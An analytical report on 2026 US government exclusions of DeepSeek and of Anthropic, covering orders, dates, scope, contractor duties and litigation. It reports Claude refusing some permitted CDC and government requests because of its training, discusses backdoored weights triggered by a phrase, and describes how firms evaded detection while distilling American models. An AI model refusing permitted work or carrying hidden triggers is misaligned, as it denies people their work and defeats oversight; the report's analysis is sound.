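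The results also age quickly. By October 2026 DeepSeek was releasing versions of V4.1, which may be more or less secure than the models CAISI tested in 2025. Press accounts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order mention forensic analyses and open-source security research but not CAISI's evaluation, which officials did not need in order to act.

### The orders and their dates

The FASC recommended action against DeepSeek. Its recommendations are not public, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, so outsiders know about this one mainly from the orders that followed. The most detailed is DHS's Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 (docket DHS-2026-0628). MeriTalk reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on July 24, 2026. DHS put the notice on public display on October 19, and the Federal Register published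 it the next day.

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* instead dates Mullin's letter to June 26. The July date is much better supported. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives it as the date on the order, and the law firm Wiley gives it as the day the order took effect. CyberScoop also says that agencies must apply for exceptions 60 days in advance, while the other accounts describe a window of 60 days after the order was issued, which matches the terms of the DHS order against Acronis.

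DHS may have kept its order against DeepSeek quiet until after President Xi's visit, but slow administration explains the 88-day delay at least as well. DHS took 91 days to publish its order against Acronis, a Swiss company. Relations with Beijing were delicate while the DeepSeek order was unpublished. President Trump was due to host Xi in September, and Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) carried a report on June 17 that Washington had held back a blacklisting to avoid escalating tensions.

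The delay had practical consequences, whatever its cause. The 60 days for requesting exceptions ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably had the order by then, but a contractor that did not know about it could not urge its customer to seek an exception. It might even have delivered a DeepSeek-based tool in August that the agency had already been told to remove. The contractor would not have missed its reporting deadline, which runs from the day it identifies the product, but it would have lost three months in which to find a replacement.

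The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring found the full text of both in the spreadsheet of orders on SAM.gov, but no reasons for either. The public case against DeepSeek is therefore the one DHS made.

### Testing DHS's reasons

DHS argued that DeepSeek could cause harm in several ways. Most of them arise only when someone uses DeepSeek's own service.

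| DHS's concern | DeepSeek's app or hosted models | Published weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and user data go to servers in China | Applies | Does not apply, because the data stays on that server |
| Chinese law lets the state reach into private companies' systems | Applies | Does not reach the data, but could affect what DeepSeek builds into later versions |
| DeepSeek collects personal details and may fingerprint users' devices | Applies | Does not apply, because users need no DeepSeek account |
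| The iOS app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the iOS app | Does not apply |
| The model may contain malware or other weaknesses | Possible | Possible |
| The model may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies |

The strongest concern is about data. DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) name Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence as the owner and operator of its products and services, so users deal directly with a company under Chinese jurisdiction. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* cites evidence that the app sent data to Chinese-owned servers despite the company's denials. Any hosted AI model receives its users' prompts, as CyberScoop notes, and American services also collect personal data, but the services differ in which government can demand the records. Mullin warned that prompts, alone or combined with public data,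 could yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. For instance, a series of questions about one unannounced sanctions target could reveal an investigation.

The security firm NowSecure found flaws in DeepSeek's iOS app that justify keeping it off government iPhones, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. DHS also used these flaws to support a broader claim, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Its next sentence, which begins with "Indeed", cites the research on the iOS app, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. But the app is separate software from the model it connects to, so weak encryption in the app is no evidence that a downloaded file of weights contains malware.

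A stronger argument about the weights is that a developer could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, and then, for example, to write insecure code. Inspectors cannot reliably rule this out by examining the weights. No one has publicly shown that DeepSeek did this, and Teleamazonas' *China critica la prohibición estadounidense de la IA DeepSeek en sus agencias* (2026) reports no known security incident involving Chinese models. However, the law lets officials act on risk before any harm occurs, and they can cite the weakness to hijacking that CAISI measured.

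So for weights on an American server, DHS is left with an unproven suspicion of hidden flaws and a better-documented concern about the model's quality and resistance to attack. Those concerns might justify a ban in sensitive uses, but it is harder to see why they require one everywhere, including for an analyst who summarises public documents on an offline computer. The FASC had to rule out less intrusive measures. An obvious one was to ban the app and the hosted service but allow downloaded weights on servers that the government controls. Because the recommendation is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the council considered that option or, if it did, why it rejected it.

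A flat ban does have practical advantages. An agency often cannot tell whether a contractor's tool runs the weights locally or calls DeepSeek's servers, and a contractor can switch between the two with a small software change. Checking every tool continually would take staff that many agencies don't have. American alternatives are also available. These reasons may be enough for a buyer that values certainty.

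### How far each order reaches

The civilian order covers federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and the systems that hold their most restricted intelligence. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to Crowell & Moring, the inclusion of products built with DeepSeek makes this order broader than the other two.

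This is a strange result, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies hold the more sensitive data. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an unmodified DeepSeek model inside another company's software is arguably still a DeepSeek product. A contractor that retrained the model, or used it only to generate training data for another model, has a better argument that the two narrower orders don't apply.

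Even the civilian order treats third-party products inconsistently. The exclusion part, as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), names DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products". Only the removal part mentions third-party products. Read literally, the order would let an agency buy a DeepSeek-based tool and then require the agency to remove it. Other accounts, including The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026), read the purchasing ban as covering such tools too. A sensible contracting officer will follow the broader reading, since there is no point in buying a tool that must be removed immediately.

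The phrase "DeepSeek implementations" will be harder to interpret. It plainly covers a tool that calls DeepSeek's interface or runs its weights, and it probably covers a tool built on a retrained copy of those weights. It is much less clear whether it covers models trained on DeepSeek's output, which other developers have built and DeepSeek itself has published, using Meta's Llama and R1's answers. Nor is it clear whether it covers an ordinary payroll program that a programmer wrote partly with DeepSeek. "Developed using" could cover all of these. But the payroll program contains no DeepSeek model and sends nothing to China, so DHS's concerns about data would not apply to it. At most, DHS could justify checking the code for security flaws.

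The makers of these third-party products seem to have had no chance to object, because only DeepSeek, as the named supplier, was entitled to notice and time to reply. An American firm that built a product on DeepSeek's free weights could lose its civilian government customers without a hearing.

FASCSA orders do not restrict what companies do outside government work. Mayer Brown (2026) contrasts this limit with President Trump's statement that contractors could have no commercial activity with Anthropic.

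### A contractor finds a DeepSeek model

Suppose a company supplies a civilian agency with software for handling benefit appeals. One feature summarises case files. A subcontractor built that feature on a retrained DeepSeek model, which runs on an American cloud server.

The company reads about the DHS order in late October 2026, finds the FAR clause on such orders in its contract, and begins its reasonable inquiry. Its records list the summarising feature but not the model inside it, so it writes to the subcontractor. The subcontractor confirms on Monday, November 2, that the model came from DeepSeek.

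The company must send its first report to the government within three business days, by Thursday, November 5. A second report is due within ten business days of the first. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the second report covers efforts to limit the problem and prevent it from recurring. If the company filed its first report on November 5, the second would be due by November 20, allowing for Veterans Day. It might describe how the company has cut off the feature's outside connections and now requires subcontractors to name every model they use.

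The agency meanwhile has to remove the feature immediately. DHS gave agencies 180 days to remove Acronis products but no grace period for DeepSeek, perhaps because many agencies had already blocked it and few had built systems around it. Staff have to read the files themselves until someone finds a replacement model and tests it on real case files, since a different model may leave out facts that the old one included.

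An exception could have given them more time, but the agency has to request one, and in November it is too late. If the agency had discovered the model itself in August, it could have asked DHS to exempt the product, waive part of the order or extend the time for compliance. ExecutiveGov lists what a request must contain: the order and provisions it concerns, the product, a justification such as the effect on a critical function, and how the agency would reduce the risk. The agency could have argued that removing the model suddenly would delay benefit decisions and that the model had no connection to China. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides such requests in writing. It can also help agencies that lack the technical staff to comply.

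DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, keep fuller logs and control outgoing data until they finish removing DeepSeek. In this example, those measures would show whether case files were leaving the server, but caseworkers would still have to check the model's summaries against the files for missing facts.

### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, between the signing and the publication of the DHS order, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a different accusation, that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had distilled American models without permission and on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

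*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens of text. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

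They accused DeepSeek of using the material to train R1 and V3, particularly in reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also disputed the $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. Moonshot had allegedly used American models since mid-2025 to improve its Kimi models at programming and mathematics. By mid-2026, Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

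The agencies described how the companies avoided detection. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and spread requests across the accounts, so that no single account exceeded its limit. They also sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems moved the traffic to another.

The agencies advised American developers to look for signs such as round-the-clock use without human pauses, or one subscription carrying as much traffic as a whole company. Developers can then subtly alter the answers they give a suspect, or move it to a weaker model without notice. Legitimate customers could get worse answers too. A government contractor that processes documents automatically all night would show some of the same signs, and if a developer misjudged it, the contractor might not notice the errors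 until they reached an agency.

The advisory bans nothing, and it did not prompt the DHS order, which Mullin had signed more than six weeks earlier. It concerns distillation, which can breach an American company's terms of use and help a competitor catch up, but does not necessarily make the resulting model dangerous to whoever runs it. The exclusion statute is about risks to government systems and the data on them, so distillation alone would be weak grounds for an order.

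DHS's reasons about data and Chinese law, however, would apply to any other Chinese company that hosts its models in China. The three orders name only DeepSeek, so an agency could replace it with Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen and still comply with all of them. CyberScoop notes that those models have also worried national security officials. The council may have started with DeepSeek because it was the best known and agencies had already restricted it. Excluding companies one at a time will also tend to lag behind developers that release new models every few weeks. DHS signed its order against Acronis a week after the DeepSeek order, but none of the civilian orders published by the end of October was against any of the other five companies in the advisory.

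### Replies from China

Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the distillation allegations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately comment.

After the DHS order became public, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, an AP report carried by Boston 25 News. China's commerce ministry went further than Mao, calling on the United States to revoke the measures, which it said disregarded what Trump and Xi had agreed. It proposed using the two countries' new AI dialogue and threatened to take "all necessary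 measures", without giving specifics. In their reported comments, neither ministry addressed DHS's central point that Chinese authorities could obtain data from DeepSeek's servers.

*China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who argued that the order would substantially raise AI costs for American agencies and their contractors. That seems exaggerated for agencies, because many had barred DeepSeek since early 2025 and CAISI found at least one American model cheaper for similar work. The claim is more plausible for contractors, who must now search their products for a free model that a subcontractor may have used without telling them. Ma also expected little effect on DeepSeek's use worldwide, because anyone can download the weights. He is probably right, though Beijing had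 proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models the week before the order became public.

DeepSeek has 60 days from the day it received notice to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. If DHS notified the company when Mullin signed, the deadline passed around September 22. If the Federal Register notice was the first it received, it has until December 19, 2026. Unless a challenge succeeds or DHS rescinds the order, it stays in force and the secretary must review it by July 24, 2027.

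## Anthropic and the Pentagon: from contract dispute to exclusion

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used the Pentagon's own powers to exclude Anthropic, whereas DeepSeek's exclusion began with an interagency council. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model when Hegseth signed the exclusion on March 3, 2026, a week after giving the company an ultimatum. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts. She ruled against the Pentagon under one of the two statutes Hegseth had used, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other.

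### A supplier with a Top Secret clearance

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used it in connection with "various military operations", according to a D.C. Circuit order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic also trained a set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon had access to them through other companies' platforms from March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, these models handle classified material better than ordinary Claude models, which may refuse to work with it.

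The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

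Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A monitor inside Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably not have known unless someone told the company.

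### The demand for every lawful use

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued about this by email and exchanged draft contract language.

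On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the department's demand a general rule in his AI strategy memorandum, which told officials to put an any-lawful-use term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. One subsection was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That instruction left Michael less room to compromise, because any limit he conceded to Anthropic would be an exception to it, and other vendors could ask for the same.

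Anthropic had different reasons for each prohibition. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could have grave consequences. That objection might weaken as models improve.

Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about Americans than its analysts could ever read, but a model can read and connect them all. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have met this objection. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

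Amodei presented the limits as technical advice. He wrote to Michael on January 15 that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. But Anthropic also said that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which is a moral commitment that better test results would not necessarily change. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

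Both sides argued their case publicly. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

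### Why the Pentagon wanted no limits

The Pentagon's first argument is about who is accountable for military decisions. Voters choose the President and Congress can question the secretary, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Congress and the courts already determine which surveillance and weapons are lawful, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions can stop the government from doing something they allow. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty that follows when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

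Someone also has to interpret the limits, and the two sides could disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or how much human supervision keeps a weapon from being autonomous. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. A commander under attack may have no time to call, and would have to plan for the possibility that Anthropic would refuse.

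An Anthropic executive had already questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, which led Michael to doubt that the company would keep its software running. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use of its tools.

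Claude might also refuse a task because of its training, even if the contract allowed it. In 2025 it declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result. But soldiers whose request is refused during an operation can't wait for a fix. The D.C. Circuit also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

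The Pentagon's last argument was that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and so can change how the model behaves. The Pentagon could freeze the version it has, but that version would soon be outdated. As the D.C. Circuit put it, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". DHS had a similar worry about DeepSeek's weights.

Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before they approve it. The Pentagon therefore decides whether a new version goes into use.

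The any-lawful-use term would have settled who decides which uses to allow. It would have done much less to prevent refusals or hidden changes, since a company can sign the term and still train its model to decline certain requests. Government lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which implies that the concession Hegseth had demanded would not have removed that risk.

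These technical worries also apply to every other vendor, and the Pentagon conceded in court that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, but treating Anthropic as a security threat also required a reason to trust it less than its competitors.

### From the ultimatum to the posts

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on Tuesday, February 24. According to Heck, whose account the Pentagon does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was insecure or might have been compromised.

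At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill orders for national defence, to require Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

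On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that the technology could not safely be used for some purposes.

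At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War, and he told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He called the decision final and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, though the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

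Hegseth announced the decision before the formal process began. Michael completed a risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday, so officials had two working days to produce the analysis. Government lawyers replied that a secretary may properly have a preference before that process begins.

Hegseth acted under both section 3252 and section 4713. The section 3252 decision excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems. The section 4713 decision was much broader. Anthropic's brief quotes the notice as applying "[a]ll" the actions the statute permits to "[a]ll" covered procurements and "[a]ll" of the company's products. Hegseth relied on section 4713's exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic had no chance to respond first.

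Anthropic received both letters on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Essential and dangerous at once

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act seems to contradict the exclusion. To invoke the Act, Hegseth would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security, but excluding Anthropic meant treating its products as a danger to military systems. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

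The two threats are easier to reconcile if Hegseth's concern was who controlled how Claude was used. The more the military relies on a product, the more harm its supplier can do by withholding it. A secretary worried about this might first try to force the supplier to drop its conditions and, if that seemed impossible, look for another supplier. The six-month transition fits this explanation, because the Pentagon needed time to replace a tool it was using. Michael's email fits too, because a contract without the two prohibitions would have given him what he had wanted from the start.

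These choices are much harder to reconcile with a fear of secret tampering. A company forced to supply its product would have more reason to tamper with it than one that had agreed to sell, so a department that expected Anthropic to poison a future version of Claude would hardly have considered compelling it to provide more. The Pentagon's conduct fits a struggle over control, but the definition of supply chain risk concerns what someone might do to a system, so Michael had to argue in his memorandum that Anthropic might tamper with Claude.

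### Michael's risk memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum, which judges whether Anthropic could be trusted, contains nearly all of the Pentagon's written analysis. He wrote it while he was the department's main negotiator in difficult talks with the company, so he knew the dispute well but was badly placed to give an independent opinion on it.

The department's regulations assign this kind of assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Congress removed that requirement from section 3252 in 2024, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulation. Michael later said his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments during reorganisations in 2025 because of its expertise. This makes some sense, since the questions about Claude were largely technical.

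The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer formally recommended the exclusion. They said they had consulted "procurement and other relevant officials" and relied on a risk analysis from the chief information officer, but the analysis they attached was Michael's. Judge Lin's account mentions no contribution from the agency that had vetted Anthropic for 18 months. The file also included a contractor's due diligence report dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum. She found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

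| Michael's claim | His basis for it | What emerged in court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Its ability to change guardrails and model weights, and its attitude | Anthropic has no access to installed models, and government lawyers stopped relying on this claim |
| Claude could "drift" or contain hidden biases or backdoors | The opacity of AI models | Installed models do not change by themselves; the Pentagon tests new ones and offered no evidence that its tests would miss such flaws |
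| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Its remark on December 4 about calling for exceptions | No evidence that it sought any control beyond its usage limits |
| Anthropic objected to a permitted military use | One executive's question to a software vendor | Michael identified no attempt to stop the use |
| Anthropic had become hostile | Its statements to the press during negotiations | It did speak publicly, and so did the Pentagon |

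Michael wrote that the risk grew from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". He said it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role. He then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and, finally, the questions about the military operation.

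Anthropic's comments to reporters were not the only reason the rating went up. Michael's first reason was the contract terms, which the Pentagon had objected to since autumn. But he also treated public criticism as a separate reason for distrust. Judge Lin found no discussion of supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

Michael's list also may not be chronological. He presented the questions about the disputed operation as the final aggravation. If press accounts are right that the operation was the January 3 raid, however, it took place before both Hegseth's instruction and Amodei's February interview. Michael may have been listing his reasons by weight, but the list does not show that the danger grew steadily as Anthropic's behaviour worsened.

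A public quarrel is some evidence that a supplier is a risk, because a company with strong moral objections to its customer's plans, or one of its employees, might later act on those objections. Anthropic's lawyers replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and then secretly subverted its systems. Their argument seems stronger, because Anthropic gave the Pentagon good reason to inspect its next model closely by announcing its objections, and a saboteur would want to avoid that scrutiny.

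The department's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim about interference during operations and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access to an installed model was "not DoW's true concern". The Pentagon had meanwhile begun auditing the Claude models it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim the audit had found any.

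Michael said the department had considered milder measures than exclusion, but neither his memorandum nor the rest of the record describes them. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end, or kept its current version of Claude and declined every update while it looked for a replacement. The Pentagon later argued that ordinary contracting powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a serious argument, because Claude reaches the military inside many other companies' products, and the Pentagon would have had to ask each company how it used Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid that work, but Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum.

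### OpenAI's deal and the other vendors

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a message to his staff, which the news site The Information published on March 4, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and said that much of what the two had told the public was "straight up lies". He was writing in anger about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the message is much better evidence of Anthropic's view than of what OpenAI had signed. Government lawyers later cited it as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, though Hegseth had signed the exclusion the day before The Information published it.

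Hegseth's January instruction covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so it applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Unless the department made an exception, none of them could keep a contractual ban on a lawful use. They could still limit their models through training or filters. A "safety layer" would be such a limit if the term means software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The Pentagon might well prefer this to a contractual ban, since the vendor would no longer be claiming a right to decide which missions are acceptable. But Anthropic's written prohibitions were easier to plan around in one respect, because a filter can block a legitimate request in the middle of an operation without anyone having agreed in advance what it should block.

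Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

### Taking Claude out

On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memorandum ordering every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Officials also had to take Anthropic off their lists of approved products and vendors and write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". Contractors had the same 180 days to comply. Counting from March 6, the deadline fell on September 2, though Judge Lin dates the memorandum to March 5, while the D.C. Circuit and Anthropic give March 6.

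According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had cancelled the $200 million agreement. But government lawyers later argued to Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. She replied that this was because of her March 26 preliminary injunction, which had suspended the section 3252 exclusion and the February 27 directives.

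The injunction did not cover section 4713, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under that law. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that, after the California ruling, the administration removed its labels from Anthropic and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. A contractor could therefore read in the same month that the government had restored access to Claude and that the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force.

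The government's lawyers described the restrictions differently in the two courts. In California, according to Mondaq, they said the section 3252 decision would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a national security system. In the D.C. Circuit, they wrote that section 4713 bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". A contractor's engineer who used Claude to write code for a Pentagon system would therefore have complied with the section 3252 decision but probably violated the one under section 4713.

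According to Mondaq, many contractors certified as a precaution that they did not use Claude, rebuilt internal tools around other models, and stopped using it for bids, software, document review and data analysis. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had no clear guidance about products that already contained work done with Claude's help. DHS created the same difficulty when it ordered agencies to remove products "developed using" DeepSeek. A company can remove a model from its computers fairly easily, but it may have no record of which lines of its code the model wrote.

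The effects spread beyond the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the exclusion, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was asking a court for help when it gave this estimate, which assumes that the ban on all commercial activity would have taken effect. The Pentagon countered by pointing to Anthropic's growth in the spring, after the injunction had begun to protect the company, but Judge Lin gave this little weight.

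The Pentagon had apparently not finished removing Claude by late summer. In her order of August 27, six days before the deadline, Judge Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" in the department. By then, officials elsewhere in the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying it. On June 3, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on September 25 left the section 4713 decision in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

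## Two courts review the Anthropic exclusion

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9, 2026, because challenges to exclusions under the two statutes Hegseth had used go to different courts. It challenged the section 3252 exclusion in the district court for Northern California, where it is headquartered. In the same suit, it also challenged the February 27 posts by President Trump and Hegseth. It had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

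Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. A D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Both judgments stand for now because each court reviewed a different exclusion and neither can overrule the other. Hegseth's narrower exclusion, under section 3252, is void, while his broader one, under section 4713, is in force.

### The March injunction and the April refusal of a stay

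Lin first acted on March 26, issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case. It suspended the section 3252 exclusion and both February 27 directives. The order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also barred agencies from sending employees or contractors any instruction that furthered Trump's directive. The Pentagon could still use lawful means to drop Claude and switch to another vendor.

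That freedom counted against the Pentagon's explanation. Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". A law firm's update on Chambers, a legal directory, quotes her describing Trump's directive as "a permanent debarment". Debarment, the usual way to ban a contractor from federal work, gives the contractor notice and a chance to reply. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk memorandum, called the ruling "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

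Lin delayed the order for seven days to give the government time to respond, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

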